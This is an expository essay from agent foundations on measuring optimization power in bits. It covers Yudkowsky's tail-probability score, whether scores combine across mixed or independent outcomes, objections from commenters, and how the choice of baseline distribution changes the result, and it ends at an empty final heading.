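# Measuring optimization power, and whether the measure combines across outcomes

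## What is being measured

Optimization power measures how strongly a process moves the world towards outcomes that rank high by a given standard. The process can be a person, a chess program or natural selection, and the standard can be any ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a theoretical field that tries to define agents, goals and optimization mathematically. Its usual form comes from essays that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. The unit is the bit, borrowed from information theory.

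*Optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, warns that the terminology has not settled. It reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky's usage doesn't take time into account, so a quick success and a slow one score the same if their outcomes are equally good.

### Knowing the end without the route

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a local friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each crossing, but he can predict before getting in that the ride will end at the airport. He would predict the same if the friend lived across town and had to make completely different turns. Forecasters normally start from the present and calculate forwards step by step, as an astronomer does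 to predict where the planets will be. The passenger can predict the destination without working out the turns, because he knows that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the city.

A chess example in the same essay introduces degrees of skill. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to distinguish the move Garry Kasparov would make in a given position from the move a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", would make, so he would offer the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, but only about how the game ends. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov and less on draws and losses, and the size of this shift can vary.

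An early commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can calculate a ball's path through a pinball machine, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Other commenters replied that the ball's destination can be predicted without referring to goals. Anyone who knows how the ball behaves at each bumper can work out where it will finish, whereas someone given only the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves could not predict his win without also knowing that he is trying to win. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization* (2026), last edited by Yudkowsky in May 2026, draws a similar line. A ball on a mountainside follows the local slope until it gets stuck in a pit, so an observer predicts its path better by following the slope than by supposing that it is heading for the valley. The moves of the chess program Stockfish,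 by contrast, make sense mainly in light of where they lead. Neither reply gives a sharp border, and another commenter thought there was none to find because everything optimizes a little and some things optimize much more, in which case a scale would be more useful.

Yudkowsky had other reasons for wanting such a measure. *Optimization* (2008) recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested quantifying the intelligence of an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to count these resources as intelligence. He would instead measure what the system achieves and divide by the resources it used, which requires a measure of achievement that applies to very different systems. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) adds that an outcome that would be wildly improbable without an optimizer is evidence that there is one. It also concedes that nobody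 will be able to calculate the number exactly for the vast majority of real problems. Yudkowsky uses the measure as an ideal against which to judge rougher methods, much as people use probability theory without ever updating on all possible hypotheses.

### Eight places to end up

Suppose the ride to the airport can end in eight places, numbered from 1, the worst, to 8, the door of the departure hall. Each place is an outcome, one complete way for things to turn out, described in as much detail as anyone cares about. The numbering expresses a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better and may contain ties. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Two passengers can have the same ordering even if one would be almost as happy at place 7 as at place 8 and the other would miss a flight by ending up at place 7.

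That gap matters once chance is involved. A gamble is any probability distribution over outcomes, such as even odds of place 8 and place 1. The ordering doesn't determine whether this gamble is better or worse than place 5 for certain. A utility function does, because it assigns numbers to outcomes and ranks gambles by their averages. If the utilities are the place numbers, the gamble averages 4.5 and the certain 5 is better. If place 8 is worth 100 and the other seven keep their values, the gamble averages 50.5 and is far better. Yet both functions rank the eight places in the same order. This is why Yudkowsky, in *Optimization*, acknowledged that judging a mind by its uncertain prospects requires a utility function, not just a ranking.

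John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average of some utility function. But *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) stresses that the theorem determines this function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. For example, multiplying every place number by 10 and adding 50 gives utilities from 60 to 130. The even gamble between places 8 and 1 then averages 95 and the certain place 5 scores 100, so the agent still chooses place 5. The two scales are related like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and ratios of differences are the same on both. The step from place 5 to place 8 is three quarters of the step from place 1 to place 5 on either scale.

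The utility a driver adds is not yet a usable measure of the driver, because the amount depends on the scale. Random driving averages 4.5 on the first scale, so a driver who reaches place 8 adds 3.5. On the second scale, the same driver adds 35. Both figures are correct, but neither can be compared with the figure for another driver and another passenger until someone fixes the unit.

The last two ingredients are the distributions needed for the comparison with random driving. The baseline distribution, written p, gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the process were absent or inactive. A car that turns at random is equally likely to end in any of the eight places, so p is 1/8 for each. Random turning is only one possible baseline, and the choice matters a great deal. The achieved distribution, written p_a, gives the probabilities of the outcomes given what the process does. For a fairly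 good driver, p_a might be 1/2 for each of places 7 and 8 and 0 for the worse places. Both distributions are gambles, and so is a guaranteed outcome, which has all of its probability in one place.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses similar pieces to define an optimizer formally. The definition takes a starting distribution, a value function and a nonnegative number k, the optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As k grows without limit, the average value approaches the highest value of any outcome. The definition takes k as given, whereas someone measuring optimizing power has to work it out from the baseline, the standard and what happened.

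### Counting halvings

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you halve it to reach 1. Eight places halve to four, then two, then one, so log₂ 8 = 3. The logarithm of a number that isn't a power of 2 is not a whole number. For example, the wiki entry gives 19.9 bits for hitting a one-in-a-million target.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon (1948) chose logarithms to measure information largely because they were convenient. Adding one relay, a switch with two positions, to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states but adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. This fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Three quantities built on this logarithm recur in the work on optimization.

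Surprisal, or information content, is a property of a single outcome. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, one side of a fair coin has 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, so it measures how uncertain the result is. The baseline has eight places, each with probability 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, so its entropy is 3 bits. The fairly good driver's distribution has two places, each with probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit.

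KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. D(q||p) is the average of log₂(q/p) over q. For the fairly good driver, the ratio is (1/2)/(1/8) = 4 at both places where this driver can end up, and log₂ 4 = 2, so the driver's distribution departs from the baseline by 2 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them here makes the divergence infinite, because random driving gives some probability to six places where this driver never ends up.

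None of these formulas uses the ranking. A driver who is equally likely to end at place 1 or place 2, the two worst, has the same entropy as the fairly good driver and the same 2 bits of divergence from the baseline. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the general point that a prediction has only one world to match, so it can be scored more or less objectively, whereas steering has a free parameter, the destination. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards opposite results. A measure of optimization therefore needs an outside standard. Yudkowsky's measure, the tail score, uses the ranking as that standard by taking the surprisal of doing at least this well. Places 7 and 8 together have a baseline probability of 2/8, so a driver who ends at place 7 scores 2 bits.

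### Two ways of combining

Ask whether such bits combine, and there are two things the question could mean.

Suppose a taxi firm tosses a coin and sends either Ann, who always reaches place 8, or Bob, who always reaches place 5. Only one ride will take place. Should the arrangement score halfway between Ann's score and Bob's? A measure is linear under mixing if the answer is always yes, whatever the gambles and whatever the odds. In symbols, for any two gambles a and b and any probability t,

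score(t·a + (1 − t)·b) = t·score(a) + (1 − t)·score(b).

For the eight places this amounts to being able to score each place separately and then average.

Suppose Ann drives a passenger in one city while Bob drives another passenger in a distant one, and neither ride affects the other. There are 64 possible pairs of endings. A measure is additive over independent parts if, in every such case, the score for the pair is the sum of the two separate scores.

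A measure can have one of these properties without the other. The probability of reaching place 8, for example, is linear under mixing but not additive. If a coin toss chooses between a driver who always gets there and one who gets there half the time, the probability of success is 3/4, midway between the two drivers' probabilities. But the probabilities of independent rides multiply rather than add, so two rides that each succeed half the time both succeed a quarter of the time.

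Entropy has the opposite problem. It adds across independent variables, but the entropy of a mixture is not generally the average of the entropies of its parts. Two independent fair coins have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits together. A certain outcome of place 8 has zero entropy, and so does a certain outcome of place 7, but an even mixture of the two has 1 bit. KL divergence doesn't average across mixtures either. Each certain outcome diverges from the baseline by 3 bits, but the even mixture diverges by only 2.

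Surprisal has both properties, so long as the baseline stays fixed. The probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. For example, reaching place 8 in both cities has a baseline probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 3 bits for each city. Surprisal also averages. If a different baseline gives one outcome probability 1/2 and another 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits, and a process that produces each of them half the time averages 2 bits. Entropy is also an average of surprisals, but the same distribution supplies both the surprisals and the weights. Mixing distributions changes both at once, so entropy is not linear.

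Additivity is also a reason to use the logarithm for grading forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to a blue sky and 50 per cent to dry ground, and treats the two as independent, which gives 40 per cent to both together. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5 sum to the logarithm of 0.4, so the forecaster gets the same grade whether the two are scored as one question or separately. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* presents the logarithm as the only rule that both rewards honest probabilities and gives the same total however the questions are divided.

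*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts by observing that information was a vague, informal notion until Shannon gave it standard measures, which turned out to apply on one scale across many contexts. It explores whether optimization could be measured in a similar way. The hope is to score each outcome so that the score of an uncertain prospect is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, and the scores of unrelated achievements add up.

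Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary continuously with the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely options, and to stay consistent when a choice is split into stages. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made by tossing a fair coin between the first option and the other two, then, if needed, choosing between those two with odds of 2 to 1. The uncertainty of the whole choice must equal that of the coin toss plus half that of the second choice, since the second choice comes up only half the time. Shannon proved that entropy is the only formula that meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. The additivity of entropy for independent events follows from these requirements and was not one of them.

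Shannon did not rely much on the proof, which he called "in no way necessary for the present theory." He looked for the justification of his definitions in their implications. The most famous implication concerns a source that produces H bits per symbol and a channel that carries C bits per second. Engineers can design a code that sends symbols at a rate as close as they like to C/H per second, but no code can exceed that limit. With 2 bits per symbol and 10 bits per second, the limit is five symbols per second. A measure of optimization could copy the algebra of surprisal and still lack a comparable theorem showing what a given number of bits makes possible.

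## The chance of doing at least this well

Yudkowsky's measure scores a single outcome that has already happened. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts by counting the states that rank at least as high as that outcome in the preference ordering and dividing by the total number of states. A smaller fraction means that the process has hit a smaller target.

For anything harder than a taxi ride, the fractions become tiny. Someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of those that are would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Because the fractions are so small, Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction,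 so each additional bit means the fraction is half as large.

A plain count needs finitely many states and gives each of them equal weight. Yudkowsky allows for other cases by putting a measure on the space of outcomes, which is a rule for how much weight each region carries. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the baseline distribution as that measure. The fraction then becomes the tail probability, the chance of doing at least this well without the process, and the definition is

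tail score(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x).

How to choose the baseline is a hard question in itself, but once somebody has chosen it, the scores follow. For the car that turns at random, they are:

| Place reached | Places at least as good | Tail probability | Tail score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4 | 4/8 | 1.00 |
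| 4 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 8 | 8/8 | 0.00 |

The steps get bigger towards the top. Moving from place 1 to place 2 adds less than a fifth of a bit, because the number of places at least as good only falls from eight to seven. Moving from place 7 to place 8 adds a whole bit, because that number halves from two to one. The size of each step doesn't depend on how much the passenger cares about the move.

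People often explain the 19.9 bits of a one-in-a-million result by saying that the result would take a million random tries to match. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" means. One exact meaning is the average number of independent draws from the baseline needed to get an outcome at least as good as the result. That average is one over the tail probability, or 2 to the power of the tail score. A million draws have only about a 63 per cent chance of including such an outcome.

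In 2023 Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, restated the measure as the "absolute optimization" of a state, meaning the number of bits it takes to describe how far up the ordering the state lies. He calls it "absolute" to distinguish it from the difference between two states' scores, which he expects to be more useful. He gives an example with ties, in which three fair coins are tossed and results with more heads rank higher. Three heads have a tail probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits. Any result with two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads. Any result with one head scores 0.19 bits, and three tails score 0.

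### What luck scores

The tail score doesn't depend on labels or on the spacing between outcomes. Renaming the eight places A to H, or recording each by its distance from the departure hall or the square of that distance, changes no score as long as the order and probabilities stay the same. Splitting an outcome doesn't change the score either. Suppose we list place 8 in sunshine and place 8 in rain separately, the passenger likes them equally, and they share the original probability of 1/8. Reaching place 8 still scores 3 bits. Counting states instead would give two out of nine, or 2.17 bits, which is a good reason to use probabilities.

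The worst outcome always scores 0, the lowest possible score, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst one. A driver who deliberately heads for place 1 therefore gets no penalty.

Since 0 is the minimum and other outcomes score more, a car that turns at random must average more than 0. The eight scores in the table add up to about 8.7, and dividing by 8 gives 1.09 bits. More generally, if there are n equally likely states without ties, the k-th best scores log₂(n/k), and the average is

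log₂ n − (1/n) log₂(n!).

This comes to 1.38 bits for 64 states and 1.44 bits for a thousand, and further states hardly change it.

The limit has a simple derivation. Suppose the baseline is continuous, so that no two outcomes tie and no single outcome has any probability by itself. An example is the distance between the bullseye and a dart that somebody throws at random. A random throw has a 10 per cent chance of being among the best 10 per cent of throws, a 1 per cent chance of being among the best 1 per cent, and so on. To score more than s bits, a throw has to be among the best 2⁻ˢ of throws, so the chance of scoring more than s bits is 2⁻ˢ. For a quantity that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve of these chances:

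average score = ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

No baseline gives a higher average score. When outcomes tie, or when single outcomes have nonzero probability, the chance of scoring s bits or more is at most 2⁻ˢ, so the average can only be lower. For the three coins, it is 0.82 bits.

Altair describes the same oddity using the median. Half of the baseline probability lies at or above the median state, so that state has 1 bit, and the state at the 75th percentile has 2. He remarks that 1 bit is in some sense the default amount of optimization, and he isn't sure he likes this. He would find it more natural for an average state to score zero and the worst state to score less than zero. His median of 1 bit and the average of 1.44 bits above are both right for a continuous baseline. They differ because a few draws with very high scores raise the average without moving the median.

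A low score from a single outcome is therefore weak evidence of steering. A quarter of random rides end at place 7 or 8 and score at least 2 bits.

### Is a high score evidence of an optimizer?

Yudkowsky's claim that a wildly improbable outcome is evidence of an optimizer relies on the tail score, which he says "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* identified this as the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work, which is exactly what the tail probability measures. But to judge whether there is an optimizer, an observer needs to compare the probability of this particular outcome without an optimizer to its probability with one.

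In the commenter's example, everybody knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and the outcome scores 10 bits. This outcome is evidence against there being an optimizer of the expected kind, because one would have scored higher, even though chance alone does this well only once in 1,024 tries.

The commenter allowed that the inference works if an optimizer is as likely to achieve any one number of bits as any other. On a continuous baseline, the probability density of a score of s bits is (ln 2)·2⁻ˢ. If an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000 bits, its density is 1/1,000 throughout. The ratio of the optimizer's density to the baseline's doubles with every additional bit, as Yudkowsky's remark suggests. But the ratio starts far below 1, so at 10 bits the outcome is only about one and a half times as likely with the optimizer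 as without it. At 20 bits, it is about 1,500 times as likely.

Yudkowsky didn't answer this comment, which is correct as a point about inference. Altair's comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggest a more modest reading of the score. He treats it as a measure of how much optimization there is, not as a definition of optimization, just as length is a measure of objects but doesn't define what an object is. On this reading, the tail score measures how high in the ordering the world ended up, and an observer needs other evidence to decide whether anything pushed it there.

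The observer also needs to know the ordering. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if a mind wanted precisely that sequence, and an observer can always invent such a mind afterwards. Yudkowsky raises this case himself and answers that attributing preferences to a mind has to shorten the total description of what happens. Reporting 30 tosses takes 30 bits. Reporting that a mind wanted this sequence takes the same 30 bits to specify the sequence, plus more to describe the mind. A preference that also predicts the next thousand outcomes can make the total description shorter, even with the description of the preference included.

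He adds the condition that no simpler description is adequate. If a coin always lands heads, an observer gains nothing by saying that it wants to land heads. So bits of optimization mean little when someone has fitted the ordering to the outcome, and much more when the ordering is simple or was stated in advance.

### The ceiling

No score can be higher than the best outcome's score. The best driver in the world gets 3 bits for reaching place 8, and so does a random car that happens to stop there.

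Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* took this to an extreme by imagining an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked and the coin still exists. The AI can't score more than about 1 bit, because the coin had roughly an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

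A score can be high even when there are only two possible results. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot tidies a room that can only be tidy or untidy. The robot's owner believes that without it the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so success scores 11 bits. Both examples have two possible results, so their scores differ only because a tidy room was much less likely to come about by itself.

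Yudkowsky didn't answer the coin example directly, but his essays contain material for two replies. *Optimization* recalls a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that people should regard lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. The Dyson sphere is likewise a resource spent. An AI that consumes a star to secure a coin toss has used enormous resources to achieve little, and a measure of achievement ought to give it a low score.

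The second reply is that the sphere would score very highly on a different ordering. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry huge currents at high temperatures. An engineer could recognize the cables as an extremely good way to transport electricity without knowing what the aliens use it for. Similarly, if we rank arrangements of matter by how much starlight they capture, a Dyson sphere is near the top of a vast space of possibilities. So in the coin example, the final result scores low, but the means could still score high.

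These replies defend the number but also limit its use, since the 1 bit gives no information about what such an AI might do to the solar system.

### Improbable but easy

The objection that Yudkowsky answered at most length came from a commenter who compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the tail probability is 2 divided by 2^10,000,000 and success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores less. If there were a million acceptable songs for every constant sequence, the song would score about 20 bits less, even though writing a good song takes talent and a few lines of code can produce ten million zeros.

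Yudkowsky calls this the "alternating-bits" problem in his reply. That task is slightly different, but it also has exactly two solutions, so the arithmetic is the same. He argues that the first task seems trivial only because people see the short program immediately and don't notice the work of inventing it. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every bit, yet find it very easy to sing MP3 files. Someone who guessed whole sequences at random, and learned from a black box only whether each guess succeeded, would find a song sooner than a constant sequence because there are more songs. A measure of the raw improbability of success must therefore rank the constant sequence as harder.

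Yudkowsky says the commenter has in mind "impressiveness", which is more complicated than optimization power because it depends on who is impressed. People take a certain level of intelligence for granted, so a solution they regard as obvious impresses them little, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. They also give credit for the method rather than for each use of it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made one big effort, after which each win took them little work, but Deep Blue itself had to optimize every game afresh. Yudkowsky would explain impressiveness in terms of optimization power, and he expects that starting from impressiveness instead would cause problems.

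We can account for part of this by changing the baseline from ten million random bits to the output of a randomly chosen computer program. If one random program in 2¹⁰⁰ prints ten million zeros, that result scores no more than 100 bits, even though the output is ten million bits long. Another commenter recommended a baseline of this kind, which gives short programs more weight.

Other readers objected that the shape of a problem matters as well as the size of the target. For example, if height represents value, a landscape with one hill and an equally large landscape with many can give the same chance of hitting the highest point at random. A climber who always steps upwards will reach that point in the first landscape but will probably get stuck on a lower peak in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question of effort, which depends on the searcher. Solutions that are close together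 for a human designer may be far apart for natural selection, which works by changing DNA. He also argued that an easy, mechanical solution can still involve optimization. His example was a program that plays checkers perfectly from the standard starting position, which he regards as the most powerful possible optimizer for that game.

A comparison from the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* is harder to deal with in this way. One program subtracts: given x and z, it finds the y for which x + y = z. Another takes a logical formula and finds a combination of true and false values that makes it true. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. If exactly one in 2³⁰ possible answers is correct in each task, both programs score 30 bits. But any desk calculator can subtract, while a program that solved SAT efficiently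 would revolutionize computing. Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of how much time and memory problems require, so the difference doesn't depend only on what people find obvious.

*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) makes the same complaint. Informal discussions of optimization power in AI are mostly about speed and computing capacity, yet the formal discussion doesn't mention computational complexity. The post also finds Yudkowsky's essay unhelpful for judging the pace of AI development, because it explains little beyond how to infer that an optimizer exists. The essay offers more than that, but it does lack a link to complexity. The tail score measures how rare a success is among random attempts, so finding out how much computation a good method needs requires studying the methods themselves.

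A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a version of the objection that involves no computation. An agent can press one button to produce the best possible world by its own standards, or another to produce a taco. Pressing either button takes the same effort, but the two outcomes get very different scores. The commenter concluded that a measure should reflect how hard a goal is for this agent in these surroundings. A defender of the tail score can accept the description but reject the conclusion, because the score measures where the world ended up.

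### Why bits are not intelligence

Luck without skill can also be worth many bits. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that if the village idiot were told the password to an enormous, abandoned online bank account, he would have far more optimization power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage would come from typing the password, which would never occur to Einstein, and not from status or strength. If the password is eight random case-sensitive letters and digits, there are 62⁸ possibilities, so getting it right on the first attempt is worth about 48 bits.

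In the opposite case, a vastly intelligent AI runs on a computer with sensors and a power supply but cannot affect anything outside. The world goes on as it would have without the AI, so on average the AI scores no better than a random draw. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point that wealth and power also enable people to achieve improbable goals.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and told Hanson that he didn't equate it with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. An efficient optimizer gets its results with few resources, and a cross-domain optimizer can deal with very different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human who watches them can learn from both. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

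Only the cross-domain half of this definition helps with the village idiot. Typing eight characters takes almost no effort, so dividing 48 bits by the effort makes him look extremely efficient, unless the password itself counts as a resource. But his password opens only one account, and he would be no better than before at chess, engineering or opening a different account. The money would help him with many things, which raises Hanson's question about wealth again. Yudkowsky answers it by looking at how well somebody uses the resources they have.

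That answer requires a way of counting resources, and there is no agreed one. Hanson thought that simply dividing by "resources" made little sense. He would treat output as a function of many inputs and ask how much it rises as each increases. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) argued that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else of value. On that view, what counts as a resource depends on the agent's ultimate goal, and it makes no sense to ask how efficiently the agent uses resources for that goal, because it has nothing else to save them for. In the discussion of *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), one reader proposed dividing by time, to give bits per second. Another replied that the rate would then rise with clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

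Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best, will reach the top of any finite ordering without any insight if we ignore the resources it uses. Armstrong's post prompted an argument about whether this discredits the tail score. A defender pointed out that the score depends on what a system achieves in the world, so limits on time and memory already affect it. Suppose an AI's owners will destroy it in a year unless it produces something. If it spends the year on an exhaustive search that needs a century, it achieves nothing, so it scores nothing. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores. The defender agreed, saying that the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, and that the definition doesn't work for scoring an algorithm in the abstract.

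## Choosing the baseline probabilities

From a preference ordering alone, we can tell that the world is moving toward more preferred states, but we normally can't tell which of two processes is optimizing more strongly. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that this comparison typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure. The tail score gets this structure from the baseline distribution, so the number of bits always depends on which baseline someone chose.

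Suppose a robot tidies a room with ten toys in it. Each toy ends up either in the toy box or on the floor, and the more toys in the box, the better. The robot puts away all ten.

If every arrangement of the toys is equally likely, the baseline probability that all ten end up in the box is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that the robot sends its arm one of four commands for each toy, and only one of the four puts the toy in the box. If the robot chooses commands at random, the baseline probability is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. A third baseline is what happens when the robot is switched off. If the child's father then puts away all the toys on one evening in four and none on the other three, the baseline probability is 1 in 4.

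| Baseline | Score for ten toys | Score for nine toys |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement equally likely | 10 bits | 6.5 bits |
| Random commands to the arm | 20 bits | 15.0 bits |
| Robot switched off | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Changing the units cannot convert one row into another. The tenth toy adds 3.5 bits in the top row and about 5 bits in the middle row. It adds nothing in the bottom row, because there the father never stops at nine.

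Even the standard descriptions of the measure use different baselines. Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* counts states, which gives 10 bits here. The summary in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* uses how improbable the goal would be without the process, which gives 2 bits.

### Treating every state alike

An observer can assign equal probabilities without imagining the world without the process. They are a natural choice when the observer knows nothing about the system, and Altair (2023) recommends them for that case in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*. An observer who knows a little more can use the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know, which adds as few assumptions as possible.

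Assigning equal probabilities can give different scores depending on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a dart lands a quarter of the way from the bullseye to the edge of the board. If all distances from the bullseye are equally likely, the chance of doing at least this well is 1/4, and the throw scores 2 bits. If all points on the board are equally likely, the chance is 1/16, because the inner circle has a sixteenth of the area, and the same throw scores 4 bits.

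A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a more absurd case, in which the list of outcomes includes one where the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number where they break in different ways. With a million of those, anything that ranks the first outcome highest scores about 20 bits when the laws hold, even though they were going to hold anyway.

Altair illustrates the choice with a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from a barren planet. An observer who knows nothing could treat every position in the region of space around both planets as equally likely. One who knows how much fuel the rocket carries could spread the probability over all outcomes that release that much energy. A third option is to consider only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Each additional assumption makes the safe return less surprising, so its score falls.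 Altair doesn't pick one of these as correct, because the amount of optimization is "relative to what you care about measuring against."

He makes the same point with space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of hidden craters. The probes gather in a few places, which is remarkable if we assume the planet is smooth but expected if we know about the craters.

### The world without the process

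Comparing the result with a world without the process measures the difference the process makes. The father often tidies the room anyway, so it seems right that the robot is credited with only 2 bits. We can also estimate this baseline experimentally by setting up the same messy room many times and leaving the robot out of some trials.

Altair pointed out in 2012 that leaving the process out of the baseline could mean that the matter making it up is gone, that the matter is there but inactive, or that the process never existed. These can be very different worlds. For example, a robot switched off in front of the toy box might prevent the father from reaching it, but if the family had never owned a robot, he might have learned to tidy up every evening.

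Altair thought the question was easier for an AI system in a sealed box, which has an off switch, than for evolution or a forest fire. It is much harder to imagine Earth's history without evolution but with the same chemistry, oceans and climate, since living things shaped all three. And to remove a forest fire, we would have to decide whether to remove the dry wood, wind and lightning too.

He also noticed a problem with defining the states. Leaving the agent out of the description of the world wrongly places it outside physics. But if the description includes the agent, every state contains a fact about the agent, and it is unclear which states represent its absence.

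### Random output

One commenter on Altair's 2012 post proposed a baseline that keeps the process in place but replaces its output with noise. If an AI can affect the world only through a network connection carrying a billion bits per second, it can send any of 2 to the power of a billion signals each second, and the baseline gives each the same probability. For a person, the output could be the pattern of nerve impulses traveling down the spinal cord.

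This baseline is attractive because it separates skill from physical strength. No signal from a paralysed person's brain will raise their arm, so "raise arm" isn't among their options, and not doing it doesn't lower their score. Likewise, having less freedom doesn't make a prisoner less intelligent. Another commenter liked the idea but pointed out that the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. The same paralysis does lower the score if the damage is in the brain instead of the nerves or muscles.

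The proposal also gives natural selection a baseline. Suppose a set of mutations occurred in a population and selection kept some of them. We can compare the population's reproductive success with the average success of imaginary populations that kept a random subset of the same mutations.

Altair had three objections. Many processes, including forest fires and car factories, have no clear list of outputs. Giving every output the same weight also needs a justification, especially when the observer already knows something about the process. His third objection was that random output can be very destructive. A car with randomly moving controls hits things, while a car with no capability at all stays where it is. He thought the stationary car was the better default.

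The commenter replied that a car under the control of zero intelligence is one whose controls somebody is fiddling with blindly. Most random signals do little, and they cause havoc only when they go to a machine designed to have large effects, such as a bulldozer. The forest fire's failure to fit the concept might be a good sign, since a concept that covered everything would be too broad.

I think both were right about different quantities.

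A baseline of random output measures how well a process chose among its options, while a baseline of inactivity measures what difference the process made. Suppose a driver leaves the car parked, and random control would leave it undamaged only once in a thousand tries. For an undamaged car, the driver scores about 10 bits against random output but about 0 bits against inactivity.

The score also depends on the level at which we describe the output. A later discussion gave the example of a child who struggles to pick up an object. An adult who had to choose the joint angles, the force in each muscle or the timing of each nerve impulse would do worse than the child. Similarly, if we describe the robot's output as a stream of on-off signals to its motors, and each toy needs one exact sequence of 20 signals, the tidy room scores 200 bits instead of 20.

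### Subtracting the usual drift

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) avoids both deletion and noise by averaging over the states in which a system could have started. It begins with relative optimization, which is the tail score of the final state minus the tail score of the starting state. Some systems move up or down the ordering whatever happens, so Altair subtracts the average for the system:

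counterfactual optimization = relative optimization of this run − average relative optimization over the starting states.

Suppose the side of a crater has eight equally likely places, ranked by depth, and a probe always rolls to the deepest, place 8. A probe that starts at place 1 goes from 0 bits to 3, so its relative optimization is 3 bits. The average starting score is 1.09 bits, so the average gain is 1.91 bits. Subtracting this average from the probe's own gain gives its counterfactual optimization, 1.09 bits. A probe that starts at place 7 gains only 1 bit, so its counterfactual optimization is −0.91 bits.

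Across all the starting places, these numbers average exactly 0, as they must for any system. The measure can therefore identify a run that rose further than usual, but the crater as a whole scores 0 even though it sends every probe to the bottom. In this example, a probe scores higher merely because it started low.

Altair expected the measure to clarify cases such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but hardly seems to be an optimizer. The example surprised one reader, who thought a bottle cap fails to be an optimizer for lack of robustness, as it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. The average still requires someone to choose the starting states, their weights, the length of the run and the probabilities behind the tail scores.

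### Forgetting the driver

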